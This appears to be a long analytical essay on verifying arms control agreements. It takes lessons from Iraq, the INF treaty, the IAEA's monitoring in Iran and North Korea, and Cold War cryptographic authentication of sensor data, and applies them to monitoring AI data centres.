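The American government admitted only part of this. It said it had given UNSCOM intelligence support to help find hidden weapons, but denied working with the commission to undermine the Iraqi regime. The allegation about the camera network came from unnamed government employees and from documents that the newspaper described. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, state as fact that the CIA penetrated inspection teams, but say only that the agency "reportedly" used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

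Iraq's leaders had good reason to be afraid even if only the admitted part is true, because the United States was openly trying to overthrow them. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work and were also where he lived. They wanted to interview members of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded him. Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at such sites, and that on captured recordings senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

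Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but high-level American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Baker and colleagues suggest that, for AI, the parties should presume a host that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. Iraq's case is a serious objection to this rule, which is fair only if the host can refuse a suspect device and still prove its compliance in some other way. The Soviets could do so at Votkinsk by opening the canister. Iraq had no comparable option, because any search thorough enough to clear it would also have shown how to reach Saddam.

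### Why access that reassures also exposes

Coe and Vaynman think this conflict is the main reason why arms control is rare. In their model, one state could arm secretly and another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within a given period, *k* the cost of the effort and *G* the cheat's gain if it succeeds. The monitors detect an unfinished effort with probability τ. *S* is the most that the agreement can offer the cheat for complying, which it loses if caught. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the host has no reason to cheat if

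[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the expected penalty. In the model, new weapons are assumed to become known at once, so every successful effort is detected, and the monitors catch a fraction τ of the rest. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. Monitoring must be more intrusive when cheating can succeed faster. For example, with invented values of 10 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the monitors need to detect at least a third of unfinished efforts if a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, and at least 59% if the chance is 15%.

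There is also an upper limit on how open the host can be. The more the monitoring state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If the host has to be more open than this limit allows, the two sides cannot make a deal. Surprisingly, the model implies that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, the parties could always agree on enough of it, however strong the temptation to cheat.

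The history of the 1920s and 1930s fits this fairly well. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small some of Britain's stocks of war material were.

The INF negotiations are the best evidence that a narrower instrument can help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. The later proposal was to monitor a single factory continuously, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without showing the details of a permitted one. American officials knew the Soviets could still hide some violations, but thought that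 risk acceptable.

The Soviet side fits the model less well. Coe and Vaynman report that the political leadership dropped its opposition after concluding that the military was mainly protecting its own bureaucracy and incompetence. The missiles were as secret as before, so politics changed the estimate of the danger. In a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role and argues that the uncertainty it creates can make arms control possible.

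### When a narrow measurement is enough

CargoScan could measure very little because the banned and permitted missiles differed in a large physical feature that the host could not easily disguise and was willing to reveal. The neutron detector relied on a similar difference. When a reading was ambiguous, the inspectors could ask for a canister to be opened, so the instrument's limits did not leave them permanently in doubt.

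AI work offers fewer such differences. Training and serving can run on the same chips, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a determined state could often defeat attempts to use power consumption to tell them apart. A power meter would protect the host's secrets well but leave the inspecting party unsure what the chips were doing.

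They see more promise in limiting the data that can flow between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast connections inside it and a very slow one to the outside, enough for text but not for the large volumes of data that chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. This is closer to the missile case because it creates a physical difference where none existed. It would not expose training that fits within one group, so the parties would have to decide whether training on that scale matters.

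Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready, since inspectors could count chips and install cameras now. That may be true, but by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, physical access is also the approach most likely to alarm the host, because people and cameras pick up far more than the number of chips.

### Better analysis of the same data

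*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that AI makes the conflict worse, because the programs that could find a forbidden training run in monitoring data could also find things the host never meant to reveal. A series of summary reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of faults might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records. The host also has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data years later, with better systems.

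Daley describes a loop in which a host that fears such inferences restricts the data, which leaves the inspecting party in more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the host's fear. The test-ban talks of 1963 had some of these features. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, the United States wanted seven, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests.

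The argument is persuasive for instruments that report quantities. A meter that records power every second in two bytes produces about 63 megabytes a year, and nobody can say what a future program might extract from that. The argument is weaker for instruments that never collect the sensitive part. No advance in image analysis will recover the middle of an SS-25 from a CargoScan image, because the detectors did not record it. An instrument that gives only an hourly pass or fail produces about one kilobyte a year, and if the host always complies and the device works properly, every answer is a pass and the record reveals almost nothing else.

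Inspectors can also accept a bare pass or fail more easily from a device their own side built, because they need less raw data to check the result, provided nobody has tampered with the device since. The host then has the harder task of making sure the device discards all other data, and Iraq is a reason to take that task seriously.

As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the host should be able to verify what an instrument collected, kept and passed on. The Soviets had a simple form of this when they metered the X-ray beam and watched the Americans erase images. It is uncertain whether anyone can do the same for a device full of modern electronics, and Daley calls it conjecture for AI data centres facing a hostile state. It might be easier if the two sides designed the device together.

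### Reciprocity

Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a former missile plant at Magna, Utah, while Americans did the same at Votkinsk. The Memorandum of Agreement set the same terms for both sites. Each team could have up to 30 inspectors, two direct telephone lines to its embassy, and radios that worked only on one agreed frequency.

The two sides did not have to use the same instruments. The Soviets agreed not to install an imaging machine at Magna and instead looked inside the vehicles and measured the missile stages by hand. They kept the right to bring in a machine later if they first gave the Americans enough design information to show that it could not be used for anything else.

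Reciprocity makes foreign devices easier to accept. In return for being inspected, the host gets to inspect the other side. A state that hides a transmitter in its scanner must also expect the same treatment at home, or the expulsion of its inspectors. And a state that will live under the rules it proposes is more likely to propose tolerable ones, as the Americans discovered when they pictured Soviet inspectors in their own factories. Iraq had none of these protections because it could not inspect anything in the United States. Its only answer to a suspect device was to obstruct the people who brought it.

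One-sided inspection has worked when the inspected country was compelled to accept it. Coe and Vaynman report that Britain and France both thought the Allied supervision of German disarmament after the First World War had been effective. Germany accepted that supervision because it had been defeated, and no leading AI power is in that position today. A Chinese data centre would be unlikely to admit an American device on one-sided terms, because Chinese officials already suspect American chips of containing hidden functions.

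Even a reciprocal arrangement does not remove the underlying conflict. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that can each arm and inspect, and their main results still hold. The exchange may also be unequal. During the Cold War, American officials believed that their country's openness already gave the Soviets much of the information that the United States would need inspectors to get from the Soviet Union. In AI, Daley expects that a leader hoping to turn its lead into a lasting advantage would have little interest in mutual monitoring, because a rival would gain more from the warning it provides.

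Both sides can also lose reciprocal access at once. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts that Russia suspended its part in New START's system of inspections and data exchange a year after invading Ukraine. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*), each side's inspectors lost the right to bring their detectors to the other side's bases.

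## What happens when a neutral body owns the instrument?

Unlike the inspectors under New START, a neutral inspectorate doesn't depend on a single treaty between two rivals. The IAEA has safeguards agreements with 191 states, so a dispute between two of them need not stop its cameras in either country. Each agreement still depends on the host's cooperation, however, and Iran has shown that a host can seriously interfere with instruments it does not own.

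### The IAEA's cameras, seals and detectors

The IAEA needs instruments because it has few inspectors. It had about 275 in its regular field group, according to figures it published around 2021. In 2024, its staff carried out just over 3,000 verifications at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of little more than two at each.

Between visits, the equipment maintains what inspectors call *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record showing that material they once measured has not moved or changed. Once they have measured a cask of spent fuel, sealed it and pointed a camera at it, they only need to check the seal and the pictures on the next visit. If the record has a gap, they have to measure again, and by then the material may be gone.

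The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to its own figures, reported in *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports about 55,600 items of equipment of all kinds, which cost more than €259 million and are in use at headquarters and in 59 states.

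Some of the seals are electronic. Others are simple passive devices, which inspectors can increasingly check on the spot instead of sending back to headquarters. At five storage sites, a curtain of laser light detects anyone who enters the area, so inspectors don't need to seal each cask separately. Unattended detectors measure radiation as material passes them. Many of these systems send their data to headquarters or a regional office, which saves inspectors a journey and reveals failing devices early. The IAEA says unattended equipment has preserved its knowledge of nuclear material in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access.

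The agency's cameras, detectors and electronic seals were available more than 99.9% of the time in the year to June 2025. The agency calculates this by comparing the number of failures with the number of times it used a system, so the figure measures how reliable the equipment is. If a host ordered the agency to take down a camera, the figure would not fall, because the camera would no longer be in use.

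Tolk and Zendel's rule for shared instruments is that the IAEA must treat the other party as a potential adversary with a state's resources. The rule applies equally to equipment the agency owns outright, because a government can employ a whole laboratory to study a camera and has months between inspections to work on the one in its building. The agency makes the same assumption about Canada and Iran, so neither has to take it as an accusation. This assumption leads the agency to build equipment that is hard to deceive without being noticed, but it offers no protection against a government that openly tells the agency to leave.

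### Permission to install equipment

The IAEA has no general power to put a camera in a country. Its 1968 safeguards rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bind a state only after it signs an agreement that incorporates them. Under these rules, inspectors may not operate a plant or direct its staff. The agency must take every precaution to protect industrial secrets and, with narrow exceptions, may not pass what it learns to other states.

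States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign an agreement based on a model from the early 1970s, which lets the IAEA use its own equipment for measurement and surveillance. But the agency can install equipment permanently or attach seals only if the state has agreed to this in a technical annex called the subsidiary arrangements. The agency therefore has to negotiate with each host for the right to leave an instrument behind.

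### Iran keeps the recordings

Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974. The 2015 nuclear deal (JCPOA) added a second layer of monitoring, including cameras in workshops that made centrifuge parts and a device that tracked enrichment levels at the Natanz plant. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) calls it the world's most invasive nuclear inspection regime. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, but Iran kept to the deal's nuclear limits until mid-2019.

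On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped implementing the nuclear deal's extra measures but did not switch off the cameras. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes a temporary understanding under which the agency's equipment kept recording and its staff serviced it every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, reports that Iran had promised to hand them over if the parties restored the deal. A joint statement in September 2021 put new recordings under the joint seals of the IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organisation.

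This split the powers of ownership unusually cleanly. The IAEA legally owned and maintained the cameras, and its seals would show whether anyone had opened the stored recordings. Iran kept the recordings and decided when anyone could watch them. The arrangement resembled a cryptographic commitment, but its value depended on Iran eventually releasing the recordings, which nobody could force it to do.

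The first loss came within months, in June 2021, when an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data. Iran called it sabotage, and Iranian officials suggested that the attackers might have exploited the cameras, which the agency denied. Inspectors replaced storage units elsewhere that September, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure*, Iran blocked them from replacing the damaged cameras. Iran allowed new cameras at Karaj in December, after its security officials received a sample to examine. By then, the IAEA could no longer be certain that the workshop had made nothing since June.

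In June 2022 the IAEA's board, which represents 35 governments, criticised Iran for failing to cooperate with a separate investigation. Iran responded by demanding the removal of all equipment that went beyond its 1974 agreement, including 27 cameras. The agency's inspectors began taking the cameras down on 9 June and stored them, with their recordings, at the sites under IAEA seals. The demand did not include about 40 cameras covered by the 1974 agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

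The IAEA estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the cameras were back within three to four weeks, but they were not. The gap is hard to repair because the cameras had been recording production. Inspectors can weigh a stock of uranium again if they find it, but they cannot count the rotors that left a workshop while it was unmonitored. In 2026 the agency still could not give any information on how many centrifuges Iran had.

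The seals may have worked perfectly throughout, but they protect recordings against secret alteration and don't give the seals' owner a way to collect them. Because the recordings were stored locally, Iran could withhold them and use them to bargain. If the cameras had sent each image to Vienna as they took it, Iran could have stopped later images but could not have withheld earlier ones.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

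Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and soon withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections would resume, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. Iran did not report on the bombed sites or let inspectors into them. When the IAEA's board passed another resolution on 20 November, Iran terminated the Cairo agreement. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the inspections stopped once more.

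The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, reports that the agency could not establish how much of Iran's uranium enriched to as much as 60% remained after the 2025 strikes, or where it was. Before the strikes, the agency had estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. At 60% enrichment, that stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's 25-kilogram threshold. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this material, but not what the vehicles carried.

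An interim accord between Washington and Tehran in June 2026 raised hopes that inspectors would return. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said they would first check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). By November, inspectors had still not visited the bombed sites. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and is the least worrying of Iran's major nuclear sites. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. In a joint statement, four Western governments complained of a year and a half without continuity of knowledge (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

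Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding his country responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the state broadcaster, Press TV. He has a point about the bombing, but Iran had withheld the recordings and demanded the cameras' removal years earlier.

Iran also fears leaks. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran wrote to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that inspection data must stay confidential. The reporters learned this from a confidential IAEA report, which they had seen by the day the agency circulated it to governments. Even an inspectorate that never leaked would have to know where the declared sites are, and a host that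 expects air strikes may regard a site's location as its most dangerous secret.

### North Korea breaks the seals

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored them with cameras and seals. The agreement collapsed in late 2002. That December North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and the last of them left on the 31st. Ten days later it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

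Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and carried out its second nuclear test the following month. They have not been back, although the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return among the agency's aims.

Iran reduced the monitoring in stages and for a long time left open the possibility that the IAEA would recover its record. North Korea ended the monitoring openly and within days. In both countries, the IAEA's equipment did what seals and cameras can do, which was to let the agency know promptly that it had lost sight of the plants. The agency told other governments but had no means of restarting the monitoring.

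### Chemical inspectors bring their equipment with them

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) approve a list of equipment in advance. The organisation's staff keep and calibrate the devices, protect them against alteration, and attach documents and markings that identify them as approved.

When a team arrives, the inspected state may examine the equipment at the point of entry, with inspectors present, and may exclude anything that lacks the markings or does not match its approved description. It may not bar approved equipment that the inspection requires. These rules settle most disputes before an inspection begins. The host cannot suddenly object to a whole class of instrument, as the Soviets did with the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, and inspectors cannot bring equipment that has not been approved.

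The examination at the border mainly establishes that a device is the approved model. A well-made hidden transmitter could pass it, so the host also has to trust the process that approved and stored the device. The host, however, never has the equipment to itself for months. This arrangement works for visits, but an inspecting party that wants to know which model a data centre serves between visits would have to leave equipment there. It would then be in the same position as the IAEA, relying on equipment that has been alone with the host.

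### How past agreements used remote monitoring

Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, have tried to count such arrangements. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 to compare three kinds of inspector: states that inspect each other, a new organisation that the treaty creates, and an existing organisation that takes on the work.

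Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases and on institutional inspectors in 4.9%, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in 47.4%. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at 8 to 9 times the rate of the parties' own inspectors. The researchers conclude that a multilateral AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, which would first monitor computing continuously and then visit sites to follow up anomalies.

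The work came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and the published account does not give the number of cases behind the 8-to-9 figure. With 99 mechanisms divided among several categories, a few cases can change a ratio a great deal. For instance, two mechanisms out of 41 would produce the 4.9%. If that is its source, one more case would reduce the gap between multilateral and bilateral treaties from almost tenfold to about six and a half times.

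The difference in remote monitoring may reflect what institutions and rival states inspect more than who employs the inspectors. Institutions mostly monitor civilian plants and distant explosions, where a continuous record reveals few secrets, while rival states mostly inspect each other's weapons. Rival states also did a great deal of remote monitoring with satellites and similar national surveillance. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such surveillance are in bilateral treaties.

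The researchers cite the test-ban network as an example of institutional remote monitoring, but the host states own its stations. The figure shows that institutions and continuous monitoring tend to go together, but it is not evidence that the institution has to own the instruments.

### What makes a body neutral

A neutral body needs money, staff, equipment and leaders, and it gets all of them from governments that have an interest in its findings.

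The United States has long paid about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget and is a member of its board, and it bombed sites that the agency was responsible for inspecting. This does not prove that the United States influences individual findings, but an Iranian official could reasonably wonder whether it does. A neutral body can also run short of money. The IAEA forecasts that from the late 2020s, replacing its present equipment will cost more than members have historically contributed. A government that disliked an inspectorate could weaken it without attacking it in public, by not funding replacements for its aging cameras.

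Staffing also gives the host some influence. The IAEA draws around 870 safeguards staff from nearly 100 countries, which makes it harder for one government to fill the department with its own people, as critics alleged had happened at UNSCOM. But a state may object to individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran excluded several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists on this basis. An AI inspectorate would also struggle to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put pay for nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and for senior engineers at leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hopes to work for the inspected company next year has a reason to be lenient with it. The OPCW's seven-year limit on employment discourages staff from becoming too settled, but the organisation already loses expertise because of it.

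The IAEA owns its equipment but does not design all of it. In the year to June 2025, the United States supplied a system for measuring uranium in storage cylinders, and Germany and Australia contributed software for other devices. A suspicious host could reasonably question whether an American-supplied device is neutral. The agency might address this by sharing design among countries and checking the results, as it does with laboratory work. It uses 26 laboratories across 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, together with the European Commission, and regularly tests them against one another. Under a similar arrangement for instruments, one supplier's error or dishonesty would probably be noticed. Sharing the design of an AI monitor would be harder, because few countries could build one.

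The leaders' security in office matters too. The IAEA's board appoints its director general for four years, with the approval of the full membership. In April 2002 the OPCW's member states, under pressure from the United States, dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani, in the middle of his term. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but by then he had been replaced.

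Neutrality is a matter of degree, and depends on whether any one government can cut off the funding, veto the staff, supply all the equipment or remove the director. The IAEA does reasonably well by these measures. Even so, a former official of the agency and a former American diplomat told CNN that it had sometimes played down problems, partly to avoid confrontation with Iran. Both spoke anonymously, and Iran complains that the agency is biased against it. But the motive is plausible, because an inspectorate that depends on its host's consent risks losing access if it is blunt.

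### Expulsion as a signal

Critics of neutral ownership can cite all of this as evidence that governments will underfund such a body, capture it or expel it. Defenders reply that an expulsion warns everyone else, because a host that expels neutral inspectors cannot easily justify it by blaming a rival's spies.

How much an expulsion should raise suspicion of cheating depends on how often honest hosts would also expel inspectors. Suppose, for illustration, that observers think there is a 20% chance that a host is cheating, and expect 60% of cheating hosts to expel inspectors. If only 5% of honest hosts would do so, an expulsion raises the estimated chance of cheating to 75%. If half of honest hosts would, because they are under attack or fear leaks, it raises the estimate only to 23%.

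North Korea in 2002 was close to the first case. It was not under attack, it left the treaty at the same time, and few governments had much doubt about its intentions. Iran since 2025 is closer to the second, because a country without a weapons programme might also keep inspectors away from sites that foreign aircraft had just bombed. Iran's removal of the cameras in 2022 is easier to read as a warning, though Iran presented it as retaliation for the board's criticism. Neutral ownership strengthens the signal by removing one innocent explanation, that the instruments belong to an enemy, but it cannot remove the others.

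Someone also has to act on a clear signal. On 9 September 2026, 23 of the 35 governments on the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. The previous such report, in 2006, led to sanctions. This time Russia and China can veto any measure, and CNN described the outcome as unclear. To address this difficulty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings should trigger an AI inspection automatically, without waiting for a state to make an accusation. That would remove one political obstacle at the start, but the host could still refuse the inspection, and governments would again have to decide how to respond.

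## Can seals and digital signatures protect an instrument on the host's premises?

North Korea cut the seals at Yongbyon openly. A host that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement has to interfere secretly, by changing the data an instrument sends or by getting inside its housing. Digital signatures should expose changes to the data, and seals should expose entry to the housing.

American engineers worked out many of the principles for protecting instruments on a host's premises while designing seismometers. In the early 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories was designing seismic stations to be installed in the Soviet Union to monitor compliance with a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Anderson (2020), in *Nuclear Command and Control*, describes sensors in a steel tube at the bottom of a concrete-filled borehole, which would produce about 100 million bits of data a day.

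Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's work on cryptography, had to meet two demands that seemed incompatible. The Americans needed to know that nobody had forged the data, and the Soviets needed to read every message to make sure the station sent out only information the treaty allowed. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, Simmons says he thinks this was the first application that required authentication without secrecy.

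### From a shared key to a signature

At that time, armed forces authenticated messages by adding something the receiver expected to see and encrypting the whole message. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros. If a forger without the key sends a random 64-bit string, it has a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros.

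This method used a single secret key for both encrypting and decrypting. The Soviets needed the key to read the data, but having it would also have let them encrypt a false record of a quiet day and send that instead.

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise, which was to leave the data readable and attach a short encrypted code called an *authenticator*. To compute it, the station divides the data into blocks, encrypts the first, combines the result with the second, encrypts that, and continues through the last block. The final code depends on the key and on every bit of the data, so changing a single reading would almost certainly produce a different code. The US Federal Reserve used a neater version for electronic payments, with a 64-bit authenticator that a forger would have about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of guessing on each attempt.

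The Soviets could now read the seismic data as the station sent them, but the authenticator still looked like random digits and could have hidden a short message. The Americans would therefore hand over each key after using it, and the Soviets would recompute the authenticator to check that it matched. To hide a message in it, the Americans would have had to find a key that turned the real data into the authenticator they wanted. The Soviets would have had to solve a similar problem to forge data, so both sides relied on the strength of the same cipher.

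The station could change keys so often that the Soviets would wait only about as long as a signal's round trip by satellite. Simmons acknowledges that the host ran a greater risk than the inspecting party during this wait.

Public-key cryptography, which researchers first discussed openly a few years later, removed the wait. In this design, the borehole unit has a secret key that only the Americans know, and it erases the key if anyone tampers with the unit. The Soviets have the matching public key, which lets them read messages but not create them. They can hold each message in a buffer and read it before letting it leave the country. Every message includes the station's number, the date, the time and a message number, so the Soviets cannot pass off data from a quiet day last month as today's.

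### Evidence for a third party

The Americans could still forge messages, because they knew the secret key. This mattered if they needed the evidence to convince anyone else. After the Soviet Union broke a moratorium on testing in 1961, the United States resumed its own atmospheric tests the following year. For a response like that, only the American government has to believe the data. But if the Americans wanted to persuade the United Nations, the Soviets could call an incriminating message a forgery, and the Americans could not prove otherwise.

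A party might also disown a message it had signed. As Anderson explains, it could claim that the official who generated its key had defected and that the signature was therefore false. To prevent this, the designers wanted the package to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever had a copy. Both sides would then have to trust whoever built the part that generated the keys.

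Sandia also considered having the United States, the Soviet Union and an arbiter each contribute part of a single key. This was sound in theory, but the parties would have had difficulty trusting the equipment. The designers instead chose a chain of three separate signing units, each built by one party and using a secret key that only that party knew. The data pass through all three units, and everyone has the public keys to check the result. The units can use different algorithms.

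A forger would need all three secret keys. The Soviets could not discredit a message by publishing their own key, because the other two keys would still protect it. If the Soviets and the arbiter conspired, the Americans could still tell from their own unit whether a message was genuine, although they might not be able to convince anyone else. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons concludes that each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed.

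This result means that the parties do not have to choose a single owner for the signing equipment. However, the host has to admit two foreign devices instead of one, and a failure in any unit can interrupt the chain. The parties also have to find an arbiter, which might have been harder for the United States and the Soviet Union than developing the cryptography.

### A hidden message inside a valid signature

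The host accepted foreign signing equipment because it could read everything the equipment sent. Simmons discovered that the signatures could still carry hidden information, through what he called a *subliminal channel*. If every message has two valid signatures, the sender can signal yes or no by choosing between them, and an accomplice who knows the code can read that choice. The host checks the signature it sees, finds it correct and lets the message through.

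Many signature schemes allow a large number of valid signatures for the same message, because the signer uses a new random number each time. A dishonest builder can choose numbers that look random but contain information. In one scheme that Simmons analysed, this hidden channel could carry as much information as the open message. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel would be as hard as breaking the cipher.

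He found the problem in a plan for counting missiles, with the Americans as host. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering in 1978 how to let the Soviets verify the number of Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were occupied. Anderson describes a plan to move 100 missiles around the field at random, so that the Soviets would have to destroy every silo to be sure of destroying the missiles. A Soviet sensor in each silo would sign one bit indicating whether a missile was present and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station.

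Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo in a thousand. If the Soviet equipment could send them out inside its signatures, Moscow would have a list of targets. At first a signature could hide only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular signature schemes had room for a couple of hundred.

Nobody built the system. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the National Security Agency accepted Simmons's idea in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice, and that the government dropped the plan because of its cost. One of the blog's readers doubts Simmons's account of the missile treaty behind the plan, but the mathematics does not depend on that history.

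Anderson's remedy is a deterministic scheme, in which each message has only one valid signature, so the signer has nothing to choose. The host still has to examine the scheme closely, because Simmons's simplest example was a public-key system with two secret keys that matched the same public key. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes newer equipment with the same issue, a Sandia monitor for stored items that signs its data with an elliptic-curve version of the Digital Signature Algorithm. This algorithm belongs to the family of schemes that use a random number for each signature, so a host would want to know how the monitor chooses it.

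Even with a deterministic signature, a device can hide information in the data it signs. The last digits of a seismic reading are mostly noise, and a device that altered one bit in every 10,000 could send 10,000 hidden bits a day from the borehole. The host couldn't reliably detect this by comparing the readings with those from its own seismometer nearby, because two seismometers never match to the last digit. A one-bit answer is much easier to police, provided the device sends it on a fixed schedule so that the timing carries no hidden information.

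The host may also want to read the data to remove secrets that a sensor has recorded by accident. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked on a device for this called the Red Box, which Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data Through the use of Secret and Public Cryptographic Keys*. The Red Box checks that data come from genuine sensors, signs them and gives them to the host, which can black out sensitive parts before forwarding the rest. The inspecting party can still verify what it receives, but it can't know whether the missing part was a warhead secret or evidence of cheating. The agreement therefore has to limit what the host may remove.

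### Signing inside the sealed enclosure

A signature protects data only after the instrument signs them. If the raw signal first travels along an unprotected cable, the host can replace it there, and the instrument will sign the replacement. Tolk and colleagues therefore require the equipment to authenticate all data before the data leave a tamper-indicating enclosure. The sensors, the cables that carry raw data, the stored keys and any cabinet that handles unsigned data must be inside such an enclosure or a sealed conduit.

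Signed data can travel over ordinary cables. In at least one installation, the host country's own network and computers carry and store the IAEA's data. The host can still delete data, but cannot alter them undetected. It is therefore best to sign data as close to the sensor as possible. The plant that had to add several hundred metres of sealed conduit could have avoided much of it by placing the electronics that digitised the signal nearer the sensors.

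Sandia's monitor for stored items follows three rules that Brotz sets out. It signs all data at the source, gives each message the next number in a sequence, and sits in an enclosure that destroys the secret key if it detects tampering. The inspecting party can notice a deleted message because it leaves a gap in the numbering.

Commands need the same protection as data, because anyone who can send an instrument false commands may be able to recalibrate it or turn it off. Draelos, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, advised using public keys to authenticate both the commands sent to test-ban stations and the data the stations return.

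Destroying a key quickly is difficult. Anderson gives an example from nuclear command equipment, where tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across could survive the device's self-destruction, so the programmers rewrote the software to split the keys into two parts and store them more than a millimetre apart on the chip.

Key destruction gives the host another way to stop an instrument. If the host disturbs the enclosure and blames an electrician, it will not obtain the key, but the instrument can no longer sign anything. Tolk and colleagues require every safeguards system to have a plan for restoring confidence after a possible breach. If that takes weeks and the host may continue operating, a staged accident could give it weeks of unmonitored operation.

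### What a seal can show

The simplest common seal is a loop of wire or cable. An inspector threads it through the fastening of a door or lid and joins the ends inside a small body that should show damage if anyone opens it. The inspector records the body's distinctive marks and later checks the seal against that record, so the host cannot simply fit a new seal.

A fibre-optic seal uses a loop of glass or plastic fibres instead. Inspectors can shine light through the loop to check that it is intact, and some designs give each seal a unique pattern of light. The American weapons laboratories developed a more sensitive system to guard warheads in an armoury. Anderson describes an optical fibre looped around the warheads. The system uses interference between light waves to detect a change in length of less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and raises an alarm if anyone moves a warhead.

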